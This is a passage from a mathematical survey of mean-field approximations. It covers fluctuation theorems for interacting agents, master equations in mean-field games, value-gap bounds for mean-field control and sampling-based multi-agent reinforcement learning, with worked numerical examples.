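Gast and Gaujal (2009), in *A Mean Field Approach for Optimization in Particles Systems and Applications*, proved this central limit theorem for agents who influence one another through a shared environment. A controller takes a fixed sequence of actions, and the environment fluctuates along with the population, so their recursion tracks the fluctuations of both. The proof is by induction on time. If G_t is Gaussian, so is J_t G_t, and the fresh noise approaches a Gaussian vector that is independent of G_t, so the sum is Gaussian too. They also proved that the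 fluctuations at times 0 to t are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

Gast and Gaujal need the map to be differentiable at the points the limit path visits, because a Lipschitz condition is not enough. Suppose agents follow a majority for option 1 but ignore a majority for option 2, picking option 1 with probability 1/2 + 0.9(x − 1/2) if its share x is above one half, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. The error still shrinks like 1/√N. But after a round of independent fair picks, only deviations in favour of option 1 affect the next round, so the limit law is not Gaussian. The mean share also exceeds the limit's 1/2 by about 0.18/√N, whereas a smooth map would produce a bias of order 1/N at most.

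### The conformity example

For conformists near an even split, J_t is the number a and C_t is 1/4. If we follow only the share at option 1, the recursion is

Σ_{t+1} = a²Σ_t + 1/4,

and for |a| < 1 it settles at Σ = 1/(4(1 − a²)). The exact long-run variance derived earlier lets us check this limit.

| a | Limit of N × variance | Exact, N = 100 | Exact, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.333 |
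| 0.9 | 1.316 | 1.262 | 1.310 |

The exact values are slightly smaller because the linear approximation keeps the fresh noise at 1/4 even when the population is away from an even split. The error is larger for a = 0.9, because a population of strong conformists moves further from an even split, but the approximation still overestimates the variance by only 4% for 100 agents.

### Error bars for a simulated population

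To put an error bar on a simulation of N agents, one first runs the limit model to get μ_t, then computes J_t and C_t along its path and applies the recursion. The starting value Σ_0 is zero if the starting head-count is fixed. If the agents draw their starting states independently, Σ_0 has entries μ_0(x)(1 − μ_0(x)) on the diagonal and −μ_0(x)μ_0(y) elsewhere. The average of a function φ over the population then has a standard deviation of about

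√(φᵀ Σ_t φ / N),

where φ stands for the list of its values in the different states. About 95% of runs fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the limit's prediction.

Suppose a population has 400 conformists with a = 0.5, and exactly 90% start at option 1. Over the next three steps, the limit share is 70%, 60% and 55%, so the fresh noise has variances 0.21, 0.24 and 0.2475. The recursion gives Σ_1 = 0.21, Σ_2 = 0.2925 and Σ_3 = 0.3206. After three steps, the standard deviation is √(0.3206/400) = 0.028, and the error bar is 55% ± 5.5 percentage points.

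A common shortcut is to treat the agents as independent, which gives the bar a half-width of 0.98/√N near an even split. In the long run, for conformists with a = 0.9, this bar would contain the share in only about 61% of runs.

Averaging R runs divides the standard deviation, and so the error bar, by √R, but does not change the bias of the limit model. In the earlier example with 200 of 1,000 computers infected, averaging about 150,000 runs would reduce the random error to the size of the bias after two steps.

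Averaging one run over time is less effective if its fluctuations persist. In the long run, the shares of conformists at two moments k steps apart have a correlation of about a^k. With a = 0.9, the average share over 1,000 steps is only as accurate as the average of about 53 independent snapshots. With a = −0.9, successive deviations mostly cancel, and the average over 1,000 steps is as accurate as that of about 19,000 independent snapshots. Gast and Gaujal also show that the total reward over a finite horizon has Gaussian fluctuations. Their theorem gives the joint law over time, so the variance of the total reward includes these correlations.

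Some statistics are not averages, such as the disagreement D = 2x(1 − x), which is the probability that two agents drawn at random, with replacement, hold different options. For a smooth statistic of this kind, the formula applies with φ replaced by the statistic's gradient at μ_t. Jourdain and Tse prove the corresponding theorem for continuous states. When the draws are independent, their proof replaces the limit distribution with the sampled agents one at a time, so each replacement changes the distribution only by order 1/N.

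If the gradient is zero, the fluctuations still vanish for large N after being multiplied by √N. Near an even split, D equals 1/2 − 2(x − 1/2)², which never exceeds 1/2. For 100 conformists with a = 0.5, the long-run average of D is 0.0066 below its limit. This shortfall is of order 1/N and has the distribution of a squared Gaussian variable.

### Continuous states

If agents have continuous positions, G^N_t does not converge to a density. Suppose N agents have independent uniform positions on an interval of length 1. In a cell of width h, the fluctuation √N(μ^N − μ) has a standard deviation of √(h(1 − h)). Dividing by h gives the typical density of the surplus or deficit, which is about 10 for h = 0.01 and 100 for h = 0.0001. This density grows as the cells shrink, even in the limit of infinitely many agents.

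G^N_t doesn't settle down as an ordinary signed measure either. The ℓ1 distance between μ^N and μ stays at 2 however large N is, so magnifying it gives 2√N. However, the average of a fixed smooth function φ behaves well. The number

⟨G^N_t, φ⟩ = √N(⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ − ⟨μ_t, φ⟩)

approaches a Gaussian variable, because surpluses and deficits in neighbouring cells largely cancel when φ weights them almost equally. For φ(x) = x and independent uniform positions, its variance is 1/12.

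The limit is therefore a random rule that assigns a number to each smooth test function. Mathematicians place such rules in the dual of a Sobolev space. A Sobolev space consists of functions whose derivatives up to some order are not too large. In the classical results that Jourdain and Tse review, the limit follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time counterpart of G_{t+1} = J_t G_t + ξ_{t+1}. The current fluctuation evolves linearly while new Gaussian noise is added to it.

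The test functions must be smoother in higher dimensions. For independent agents distributed uniformly on a three-dimensional cube, the Wasserstein-1 error is of order N^(−1/3), so it diverges when multiplied by √N. Testing against every Lipschitz function at once is therefore too demanding. *From the master equation to mean field game limit theory* (Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan, 2018) shows that √N is the right scale in every dimension if the test functions are smooth enough. The test functions used there have four derivatives in dimension one, six in dimension three and ten in dimension six.

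### Fluctuations at all times

The central limit theorem can hold at each fixed time without holding uniformly over time. Gast and Gaujal illustrate this with agents who pick option 1 with probability x, the share that picked it last time. This is the conformity example with a = 1. From an even split, the recursion gives Σ_t = t/4, which is correct for every fixed t as N grows. But for 100 agents, the predicted standard deviation reaches 0.5 after 100 steps, which is the largest standard deviation a share can have. The actual population eventually agrees on one option and stays there, while the limit share remains at 1/2.

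When |a| < 1, the approximation stays accurate at all times. For 100 conformists with a = 0.9 who start from an exactly even split, N times the variance never differs from its limit by more than 0.054.

In May 2026, Bourguin and Spiliopoulos published a theorem of this kind for agents who diffuse in continuous time. For a test function φ with seven bounded derivatives, it states that

W₁(⟨G^N_t, φ⟩, Gaussian with variance σ_t²) ≤ C/√N at every time t ≥ 0,

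where W₁ compares the probability laws of two random numbers, σ_t² is the limiting variance, and C depends on neither t nor N. On the original scale, the law of the population average is within C/N of a Gaussian law, while the average itself scatters by about 1/√N. The theorem doesn't supply a value for C.

The proof divides the distance into three parts. The first is the bias of the population average, which is of order 1/N and becomes 1/√N after magnification. The second is the difference between its variance and the limiting variance, which is of order 1/N once we multiply both by N. The third is the departure from a Gaussian shape, which Bourguin and Spiliopoulos bound using Malliavin calculus, a method that differentiates an outcome with respect to the random noise behind it. An outcome that depends linearly on Gaussian noise is exactly Gaussian, so one with small second derivatives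 is nearly Gaussian. In a stable system, the effect of old noise fades exponentially, which keeps the bound from growing with time.

Their assumptions are strong:

- The drift and the noise strength are bounded and have seven bounded derivatives, including derivatives with respect to the distribution.
- Two agents who face the same distribution and receive the same noise approach each other exponentially fast.
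- The influence of the distribution on each agent is weak compared with this contraction.
- The limiting variance σ_t² stays above some positive number at all times.

Taken literally, the first two conditions conflict on an unbounded space. If the drift never exceeds B, it can bring two agents together at a speed of at most 2B, but the contraction condition requires a speed proportional to the distance between them. A drift that pulls agents toward a centre in proportion to their distance from it would satisfy the second condition but violate the first. Bourguin and Spiliopoulos acknowledge that the classical model with a convex potential falls outside their framework for this reason, and leave it to future work. The stability conditions also exclude tipping points, where fluctuations can be non-Gaussian and need a different magnification.

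### When the policy depends on N

So far the policy has stayed the same as N grows. In a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its policy alone, the policy depends on N. Any difference between the N-agent policy and the limit policy adds to the fluctuation, and a difference of order 1/√N would change the limit law.

In *Convergence, fluctuations and large deviations for finite state mean field games*, Cecchin and Pelino (2017) study agents who choose the rates at which they jump between d states. Each agent sees the states of all the others and minimises the sum of three terms: its effort, a running cost that depends on its own state and the distribution of agents across states, and a final cost. Finding the exact equilibrium for N agents requires solving N·d^N coupled differential equations, about 21 million for 20 agents with two states.

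The mean-field game provides a much simpler policy, but only for a population that stays on the equilibrium path μ_t. A finite population strays from this path, and agents in a Nash equilibrium react when it does. One therefore needs to know the best response at every distribution. This is what the master equation supplies. Its solution U(t, x, m) is the expected remaining cost of an agent in state x at time t if the population has distribution m and continues in mean-field equilibrium from there. It satisfies

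−∂U/∂t = F(x, m) + min_α {L(x, α) + Σ_y α_y [U(t, y, m) − U(t, x, m)]} + Σ_{z,y} m(z) α*_{zy} ∂_{z→y}U(t, x, m),

and at the final time U equals the final cost. F is the running cost and L the cost of effort. The minimum is over the agent's own jump rates α_y. The last sum is the effect of everyone else's movement: α*_{zy} is the equilibrium rate of jumps from z to y, and ∂_{z→y}U is the rate at which U changes when mass moves from z to y.

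This equation does not depend on N. To compare U with the solution of the N-agent game, we insert U into the N-agent equations, with the empirical measure of the other agents in place of m. When one of them jumps from z to y, a mass of 1/(N − 1) in that measure moves with it, and U changes by ∂_{z→y}U/(N − 1) plus an error of order 1/N². Summed over the N − 1 other agents, these errors are of order 1/N, so U almost solves the N-agent equations. Cecchin and Pelino then show that the equations are stable enough to keep the difference between the two solutions, and between the policies derived from them, at order 1/N.

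Suppose two populations have the same starting states and the same noise. Agents in the first play the Nash equilibrium, and agents in the second all use the policy derived from U. The expected value of the largest difference between their empirical measures up to time T is at most C/N. Multiplying by √N gives a bound of C/√N, which vanishes as N grows, so the two populations have the same limiting fluctuations. The second population is an ordinary mean-field system with a fixed rule, so the usual central limit theorem applies to it.

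The limit is a Gaussian process that solves a linear equation with the same two matrices as before. One determines how the current fluctuation evolves, both through the surplus agents' own jumps and through the fluctuation's effect on every agent's jump rates. The other gives the strength of the new noise. For two states x and y, the noise has a negative covariance proportional to the total flow of agents between them, because each jump between them lowers one share and raises the other.

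This theorem also improves on a bound in the same paper. Cecchin and Pelino bound the expected largest error up to time T by a constant times N^(−1/9). For a million agents, N^(−1/9) is about 0.2. The Gaussian limit of the whole process implies that the typical largest error is of order 1/√N.

### A game in which agents avoid crowds

A small game shows how strategic behaviour affects the fluctuations. Each agent is in one of two states and incurs a running cost equal to the share of agents in that state, as in one of Cecchin and Pelino's examples. The natural switching rate is 1 per unit of time, and switching at rate α has a cost of (4/9)(α − 1)². There is no final cost.

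In the limit, an evenly split population stays evenly split, and every agent switches at rate 1. If the share x in state 1 deviates from one half, the master equation gives, long before the end of the game,

U(1) − U(2) = (4/9)(x − 1/2).

Agents then leave state 1 at rate 1 + (x − 1/2)/2 and state 2 at rate 1 − (x − 1/2)/2. A deviation from x = 1/2 decays at rate 2.5, and noise adds variance at rate 1/N, so N times the variance settles at 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20.

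Suppose instead that the agents follow the policy computed for the limit path and always switch at rate 1, whatever the actual shares. The law of large numbers gives the same limit path for both policies, because they differ only when the population strays from that path. But a deviation now decays only at rate 2, and N times the variance is 0.25, as for independent fair picks. By comparison, 100 agents that avoid crowds fluctuate as little as 125 independent ones.

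### Games with continuous states

The same comparison works for agents with continuous positions. The lecture slides *Fluctuations and deviations in MFG* (Delarue, 2017) consider agents who choose their velocity and incur a penalty on its square. The equilibrium velocity in the N-agent game differs from the velocity derived from the master equation by order 1/N. The populations following these two velocities therefore differ by at most C/N² in mean square, or order 1/N in root mean square.

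Delarue and colleagues prove the full central limit theorem for such games, including those with common noise. The limiting fluctuation solves a linear stochastic partial differential equation. The individual noise contributes a term that is Gaussian given the common noise. The common noise has a separate term because it moves all agents together, and the pattern of surpluses and deficits shifts with them.

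Both theorems assume that the master equation has a smooth solution. A sufficient condition in the finite-state case, besides smooth costs, is monotonicity:

Σ_x (F(x, m) − F(x, m′))(m(x) − m′(x)) ≥ 0 for all distributions m and m′,

and the same for the final cost. Roughly, a state must become more costly as it becomes more crowded. This rules out competing equilibria, between which U could jump. A game that rewards conformity can violate the condition.

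Continuous states require much more smoothness. The derivative of U with respect to the agent's position must itself have seven bounded derivatives in dimension one and nine in dimension three. Delarue and colleagues call their hypotheses "admittedly very strong", and many standard models with linear dynamics and quadratic costs don't satisfy them. For one such model, they prove the central limit theorem directly by comparing the explicit solutions of the N-agent game and the mean-field game. The method can therefore work where the general theorem doesn't apply, but each new model needs its own estimate showing that the N-agent and mean-field policies differ by less than order 1/√N.

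## Cooperative agents: how much value the limit model loses

A planner can solve the limit problem and give the resulting policy to N real agents. For a policy π, let V_N(π) be the N agents' expected average return, and V(π) the return the limit model predicts from the same starting distribution. The value gap is the difference between the two.

If we can bound the value gap for every policy, we can also bound what the planner loses by optimising the limit model instead of the real one. Suppose that no gap exceeds ε, that π* is the best policy in the limit model and that π_N is the best one for N agents. Then

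V_N(π*) ≥ V(π*) − ε ≥ V(π_N) − ε ≥ V_N(π_N) − 2ε,

so the planner loses at most 2ε. This argument requires both problems to allow the same policies. Plans that give different orders to agents in the same state need separate treatment.

### The proof for Lipschitz policies

Gu and colleagues prove that the value gap is at most C/√N for agents with finitely many states and actions. They leave out common noise and make four assumptions:

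- No reward is larger than R in absolute value. A change in the population's state and action distributions changes a reward by at most L_r times the ℓ1 size of that change.
- The same change alters an agent's transition probabilities by at most L_P times its size.
- Agents may react to the state distribution, but their action probabilities change by at most L_Π times the change in that distribution.
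- The discount factor satisfies γL < 1, where L = (1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_Π) is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the population map.

The proof compares the average rewards in the two models at each step. Part of the difference arises because the N agents draw their actions at random, so the realised action shares differ from those the policy prescribes. The expected ℓ1 error in these shares is at most √(8 ln 2 · |A|/N), and the resulting change in the average reward is at most L_r times the error. The rest of the difference comes from the error in the state distribution, which has expected size e_t and contributes at most (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π)·e_t. R appears in this bound because an agent in the wrong state may earn a completely different reward.

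The error recursion now reads

e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + c/√N, with c = √(8 ln 2)·(2√|S| + L_P√|A|),

and e_0 = 0 because both models start from the same distribution. Solving the recursion and discounting the errors gives

Σ_t γ^t e_t ≤ γc / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)√N).

This step needs γL < 1, because the bound on e_t can grow like L^t and the discounting has to outpace it. Altogether,

|V_N(π) − V(π)| ≤ (1/√N) · [ (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π)·γc / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)) + L_r√(8 ln 2 · |A|) / (1 − γ) ].

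(The published formula omits the factor 1 + L_Π, although an earlier line of the proof contains it.)

For fixed Lipschitz constants, the bound is of order (√|S| + √|A|)/√N. Mondal and colleagues prove a bound of the same order and show that the √|A| term disappears if neither rewards nor transitions depend on the population's action shares. With 10 states and 1,000 actions, removing that term reduces the numerator from 34.8 to 3.2.

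Mondal and colleagues also consider planners with a budget. A policy that just meets the budget in the limit model may exceed it in the real population, so they solve the limit problem with the budget reduced by a margin of order 1/√N. The resulting policy stays within the original budget in the real population, and its reward is within order 1/√N of the best. The constant in this bound is large if every policy nearly exhausts the budget, because even a small reduction then rules out many good policies.

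The discount condition is restrictive. With γ = 0.9, L must be below 1.11, which requires L_P < 0.056 even if the policy ignores the distribution. If the condition fails, the gap still vanishes as N grows, because rewards are bounded and distant steps are heavily discounted. But the recursion guarantees only the slower rate N^(−θ), with θ = ln(1/γ)/(2 ln L). For γ = 0.9 and L = 1.2, θ is 0.29.

A weaker condition is enough if an agent's current state has little effect on its next one. Bayraktar and Kara (2025), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, require γ(K_f + δ) < 1. K_f measures how strongly the state distribution affects transitions, and δ, which is at most 1, measures how much an agent's current state can affect the probabilities of its next state. Their model of a taxi fleet has γ = 0.7, K_f = 0.7 and δ = 0.6, so γ(K_f + δ) = 0.91. The same model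 has γL ≥ 1.68, so the theorem of Gu and colleagues does not cover it.

### Smooth and kinked rewards

The true gap is often much smaller than order 1/√N. Suppose 100 agents each choose independently between two options with equal probability, and x is the share that picks option 1. The limit model predicts x = 1/2, which gives a reward of zero under both −|x − 1/2| and −(x − 1/2)². The real population loses 0.040 on average under the first reward and 0.0025 under the second.

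A Taylor expansion explains the difference. Let m be the predicted share, D the error of the actual share, and r the reward as a function of the share. If r has two continuous derivatives, then

E[r(m + D)] ≈ r(m) + r′(m)·E[D] + ½r″(m)·E[D²].

The bias E[D] is zero after one step and, if the population map is smooth, of order 1/N later. Positive and negative errors of order 1/√N therefore cancel in the linear term. E[D²] is also of order 1/N, so only a loss of order 1/N remains. If r is convex, the last term is positive, and the population can earn more than the limit model predicts.

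At a kink, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If r has slope s₋ to the left of m and s₊ to the right, and D is symmetric, the expected reward changes by

½(s₊ − s₋)·E|D|,

and for an approximately Gaussian D with standard deviation σ/√N, E|D| is about 0.80σ/√N. The reward −|x − 1/2| has slopes 1 and −1, so the loss is simply E|D|.

| Population | Loss with −(x − 1/2)² | Loss with −abs(x − 1/2) |
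|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 0.0025 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 independent agents | 0.000025 | 0.0040 |
| 100 conformists with a = 0.9, long run | 0.013 | 0.09 |

A kink matters only if the population is close to it. If each of the 100 agents picks option 1 with probability 0.6 instead, the kinked reward is only 0.0008 below its predicted value of −0.1, and this loss shrinks exponentially as N grows. However, −|x − 1/2| is highest at its kink, so a planner who maximises it steers the population to the point where the approximation is worst.

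The limit model loses more value when the reward has a jump than when it has a kink. Suppose the population earns a reward of 1 if at least half of the agents pick option 1, and 0 otherwise. If each agent picks option 1 independently with probability 1/2, the limit model predicts a reward of 1, but a hundred agents earn it with probability only 0.54. The gap between the predicted and expected reward approaches 1/2 as N grows. The Lipschitz condition on rewards excludes such cases.

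### Plans that coordinate the agents

So far all agents in the same state have followed the same rule. Bayraktar and Kara give an example with two agents in which this restriction raises the cost. Each agent chooses its next state, 0 or 1, and both start in state 0. The cost is 1/2 when they are in the same state and zero otherwise. If a planner sends one agent to each state, the cost is zero after the first step. If both agents instead choose by coin toss until they are in different states, the expected discounted cost of the later steps is 0.41 for γ = 0.9. If they toss a coin at every step, as one optimal policy of the limit model prescribes, it is 2.25.

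The advantage of giving each agent its own rule shrinks as N grows. Bayraktar and Kara compare the limit policy with the best plan of a team that shares all information and may use such individual rules. The limit policy's loss is still at most of order 1/√N.

In some cases, agents can gain most of this advantage by all following the same rule. Suppose 10,000 agents can observe the present share and want an even split between two options. Two rules are optimal in the limit model. Under the first, each agent tosses a coin at every step. Under the second, each agent keeps its present option unless more than half of the agents have it, in which case the agent switches with the probability that restores an even split on average.

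In the real population, coin tosses miss an even split by about 0.005 at every step. Under the rule that reacts to the share, a surplus of 50 agents leads to about 50 departures, with a standard deviation of 7, so the error falls to about 0.0007 at the next step and 0.0003 at the one after. The bound of Gu and colleagues ranks the two rules in the wrong order, because L is 1 for the coin tosses and 3 for the other rule.

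Agreement on a policy can matter even in an infinite population. In another example by Bayraktar and Kara, the cost is zero when the population is split evenly between two states or when everyone is in state 0. If half the agents follow the policy for the first outcome and half follow the policy for the second, a quarter of all agents end up in state 1. With γ = 0.9 and an even split at the start, the total cost is 2.25, and adding agents doesn't reduce it.

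### How fast the best achievable values converge

The gap between the best values of the N-agent problem and its mean-field limit depends on how smooth the costs are and on whether several plans tie for best.

*Sharp Convergence Rates for Mean Field Control* (Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) recalls that if the costs are smooth and convex in the distribution, the limit problem has a smooth value function and the gap is of order 1/N. As with the master equation, this is because the smooth limit function almost solves the N-agent equation.

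Cecchin (2021), in *Finite State N-Agent and Mean Field Control Problems*, does not assume convexity. Agents jump between finitely many states in continuous time, and the costs and jump rates are Lipschitz in the distribution of agents over states. The optimal costs for N agents and for the limit then differ by at most C/√N for some constant C, and any optimal plan for the limit problem, when used by the N agents, has a cost within C/√N of their optimum.

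The proof treats the N-agent equation as a numerical scheme for the limit equation that replaces derivatives with differences over steps of size 1/N. If the limit value function has kinks, one can picture the argument as smoothing the function over a distance h, which changes it by order h and gives it second derivatives of order 1/h. Replacing derivatives with differences then adds an error of order 1/(hN). The total error, h + 1/(hN), is smallest at h = 1/√N, where it is of order 1/√N.

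No better rate holds for all problems in this class. Suppose, for example, that the planner has only one available action, two-state agents switch at a fixed rate and the running cost is |x − 1/2|. The gap is then the same as for independent choices at a kink. For smoother costs and jump rates, Cecchin cites a result by Vassili Kolokoltsov that gives a gap of order 1/N without assuming convexity. The actions of Kolokoltsov's planner depend only on time, and the Taylor expansion explains the result because it gives a gap of order 1/N for each such plan.

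Convexity matters because it prevents ties between different plans. Suppose agents on a line receive individual noise, each agent's effort cost is half its squared speed, and the final cost after one unit of time is minus the distance of their mean position from zero. If the mean starts at zero, moving everyone left at speed 1 is as good as moving everyone right, and the limit value function has a kink there. The kink causes little approximation error in this example. An exact calculation shows that N agents do better than the limit by (2 ln 2)/N, or 0.014 for N = 100, because noise soon pushes the mean to one side and the planner can follow it.

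Earlier work had proved a 1/√N bound on the gap for smooth costs without convexity. Cardaliaguet and colleagues say that this rate is the best possible overall, citing an example in which the costs depend only on the mean position. In the simplest version of that example, with quadratic effort costs, no other running cost and a Lipschitz final cost, the explicit solution gives a smaller gap, of order (log N)/N at most.

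Their own theorem concerns starting points from which the limit problem has a unique and stable optimal path. These points form an open set, and there are some arbitrarily close to any other starting point. On suitably compact parts of this set, the gap is at most C/N. The proof surrounds the optimal path with a narrow tube and a wider one, and bounds the probability that the N-agent population leaves the wider tube by CN^(−b). This gives

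gap in the narrow tube ≤ C/N + CN^(−b) × gap in the wide tube.

Each repetition with a narrower tube improves the exponent by b, until it reaches 1.

### Costs that depend on the exact spread of the agents

In continuous space, a cost may depend on every detail of the distribution. In July 2026, Munoz determined the best rates for costs that are only Lipschitz in the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁. The agents move on a torus (a cube with opposite faces joined), choose their velocities, and receive individual noise.

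In dimension d ≥ 3, the gap is of order N^(−1/d). No better rate is possible, because the cost function can be the distance to a smooth target distribution, and any arrangement of N points leaves spaces of width N^(−1/d) between them. In three dimensions, the best previous bound shrank roughly as N^(−2/15), and the new one shrinks as N^(−1/3). For a million agents and a constant of 1, the bound falls from 0.16 to 0.01.

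The proof has to exclude two possibilities. The N agents might do worse than the limit model predicts because they can't follow its plan accurately. Having them act as independent copies of the representative agent rules this out, since they then stay close enough to the limit distribution. The agents might also do better by correlating their movements in a way that the limit model can't reproduce.

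To exclude the second possibility, Munoz constructs a "shadow flow", a distribution that imitates the population. Each agent gets a cloud of mass 1/N that moves with the agent's chosen velocity but spreads out smoothly instead of following the agent's random movements. At short intervals, Munoz divides the total mass among the agents again so that the shares lie as close as possible to their agents. This relabelling moves no mass, so it loses no value.

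The shadow flow stays within order N^(−1/d) of the population. Its velocity at each point is an average of the agents' velocities, and the effort cost is convex, so the flow requires hardly more effort than the agents' own motion. Since the flow is a valid plan for the limit problem, the best limit cost can exceed the population's cost by at most order N^(−1/d).

In dimension one, where agents can expend effort to stay more evenly spread than independent draws, the gap is of order N^(−4/7), up to a logarithmic factor. Munoz proves both the upper and lower bounds by balancing effort against accuracy. To match a well-spread population, the shadow flow needs extra velocity to correct its long-wavelength errors. Correcting the first K frequencies takes effort of order K³/N and leaves an error of order 1/√(NK). Both are of order N^(−4/7) when K = N^(1/7), which is about 7 for a million agents.

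In the other direction, the agents themselves maintain an even spacing. Each follows a fixed quantile of the limit distribution, for example the point with 30% of the mass to its left. Munoz draws the agents' quantiles from a probability law that makes even spacing more likely, with an adjustable strength s. The resulting error is of order (Ns)^(−1/3), and the effort of maintaining the spacing is of order (s/N)², apart from a logarithm. The two are about equal when s = N^(5/7), which again gives N^(−4/7).

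In dimension two, coordination could remove at most a factor of √(log N), but the noise restores the fluctuations faster than the agents can suppress them with a worthwhile amount of effort.

The table compares the rates for N = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor in dimension one.

| Problem | Order of the gap | Value for a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex costs | 1/N | 0.000001 |
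| Finite states, Lipschitz costs | N^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Costs Lipschitz in W₁, dimension 1 | N^(−4/7) | 0.0004 |
| Costs Lipschitz in W₁, dimension 2 | N^(−1/2)·√(log N) | 0.004 |
| Costs Lipschitz in W₁, dimension 3 | N^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Costs Lipschitz in W₁, dimension 6 | N^(−1/6) | 0.1 |

### Learning with distributions as states

A planner who doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities has to learn them, which adds a further error. Like Carmona and Laurière, Gu and colleagues run Q-learning on distributions. The planner's action is a rule h that gives the action probabilities in each individual state. Without common noise, the Q-function satisfies

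Q(μ, h) = R(μ, h) + γ max_{h′} Q(Γ(μ, h), h′),

where R(μ, h) is the average reward. Their algorithm covers the pairs (μ, h) with a grid of spacing ε and interpolates between neighbouring grid points.

Ordinary Q-learning has to visit each pair many times to average out the noise. Here the next distribution is deterministic, so one visit near each grid point is enough. The error in the Q-function for N agents is of order ε + 1/√N, so a grid much finer than 1/√N brings little benefit.

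The number of grid points grows like (1/ε)^(|S||A|−1). With two actions and ε = 0.01, this is a million points for two states and 10^14 for four. In simulations of network traffic congestion, the algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods for large populations, such as those with more than 50 agents.

The policy-gradient algorithm of Mondal and colleagues avoids a grid by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. It needs on the order of e^(−6) samples to reach an error of order e, so reducing the learning error to the order of the mean-field error takes about N³ samples.

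Bayraktar and Kara also avoid a grid by approximating costs and transition probabilities with weighted sums of known functions of the distribution. A coordinator can fit the weights to data from all agents by least squares. Alternatively, each agent can update its own weights at every step from its observations of its own state, its cost and the population distribution.

Deterministic dynamics make exploration harder. If all agents randomise independently, their distribution follows a fixed path and may never reach the regions the planner needs to know about. Bayraktar and Kara therefore let a shared random signal choose the exploration policy at each step. In their simulation, this took the population through a wider range of distributions.

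Let λ bound the error of the learned costs and transition probabilities, and let M_N be the largest expected sampling error of N draws, measured as half the ℓ1 distance. If the agents calculate the distribution from the learned model instead of observing it, the loss compared with the best team plan is at most

2λ(γC − γK + 1)/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)) + 4γC·M_N/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

where K = K_f + δ, and C is the largest cost plus its Lipschitz constant. More agents reduce only the second term. If the agents observe the true distribution, the first term has an additional factor 1/(1 − γ). It seems unlikely that this extra information really makes the policy worse, so the factor probably reflects the method of proof.

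In the taxi model, each taxi is in an area with high or low demand and decides whether to relocate. A taxi receives a penalty of 7 for being in a low-demand area and 1 for relocating. Every taxi also receives a penalty of ten times the squared difference between the share of taxis in high-demand areas and 40%. Bayraktar and Kara compared the optimal limit policy under the true model with policies from two learned models. One learned model divided the possible distributions into six cells, and the other used six smooth functions of the share that could represent the true model exactly.

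For all three policies, the difference from the optimal limit value fell roughly like 1/√N. The policy from the smooth functions performed as well as the one from the true model, while the policy from the six cells had a small additional loss. Since the costs and transition probabilities are polynomials in the share, the difference would be of order 1/N for a smooth policy. The slower decline may come from policies that switch abruptly when the share changes.

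The theoretical bound is far too loose to show how many taxis are enough. Even with the true model, it exceeds 32, the highest total cost any policy could incur, when there are fewer than about 930 taxis.

### Learning from a sample of agents

Even a table of head-counts can be too large when N is in the thousands. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shrink the table by learning from only k of n agents. In their model, one global agent influences n local agents. Each local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of the local rewards.

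The algorithm first learns a Q-function for a system with only the global agent and k local agents. In the full system, the global agent draws a new random sample of k local agents at every step and chooses its action based on their states. Each local agent likewise samples k − 1 others and uses the learned policy to choose its own action.

The sample share of agents in a given state misses the population share by order 1/√k, so k replaces N in the error. Sampling without replacement makes the error smaller when k is close to n. If no reward exceeds r̄ in absolute value, the loss compared with the optimal policy is, with high probability, at most

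(r̄/(1 − γ)²) · √( ((n − k + 1)/(2nk)) · ln(40 r̄ |S||A||A_g| k^(|A|+1/2)/(1 − γ)²) ) + 4/√k,

where |S| and |A| count the states and actions of a local agent and |A_g| the actions of the global one.

The size of the table grows like k^(|S||A|). With two states and two actions per local agent, halving the error requires four times as many sampled agents and a table 256 times as large. If k grows like log n, the running time becomes a power of log n instead of a power of n, but the accuracy improves very slowly. For a million agents, setting k = log n makes k about 14 and 1/√k about 0.27.

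As with the taxis, the guarantee is too loose to be useful for choosing k in practice. For n = 1,000, k = 100, γ = 0.9, r̄ = 1 and two options for every state and action, the bound is about 32, although no policy can lose more than 20. Even for k = 10, the theorem requires about 10^15 random transitions for each update of a table entry.

Anand and colleagues tested the algorithm on two tasks. The first, called Gaussian squeeze, models controllers who send vehicles onto a main road. If controller i sends a_i vehicles and x is the total, the common reward is

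x·exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²),

where μ is a target number and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from it. In the second task, local agents start from the same position and explore a grid, for example to clean up a damaged warehouse. The global agent chooses a square region of the grid that they may not leave. The learned policies improved steadily as k approached n, and learning was substantially faster than with mean-field Q-learning on all agents.

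Gaussian squeeze tests the method on a case its theorem doesn't cover, because the reward is not an average of separate local rewards. The reward also depends on the total number of vehicles, which magnifies sampling errors. If half of 1,000 controllers send one vehicle each and the others send none, a sample of 100 controllers estimates the share sending a vehicle with a standard deviation of about 0.05, or nearly 50 vehicles. A small sample is enough only if σ is large compared with this error.

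## Self-interested agents: limit equilibria as approximate equilibria

A planner can impose a policy on the whole population, but self-interested agents follow a common policy only if none can gain by switching to another policy alone. This is easier to check in the limit model, where a single agent doesn't affect the distribution, than with N agents.

### A policy and the distribution it produces

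As in the patching example, a mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy π* and a path of distributions μ* that satisfy two conditions. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, call them optimality (π* is a best policy against μ*) and consistency (a population that follows π* produces μ*). A path is therefore an equilibrium path if finding a best policy against it and then computing the path that policy produces returns the same path. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) proves that an equilibrium exists over a finite horizon if states and actions are finite and the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the distribution. Over an infinite horizon, researchers often look instead for a stationary equilibrium, in which the policy leaves a single distribution unchanged: μ*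 = Γ(μ*, π*).

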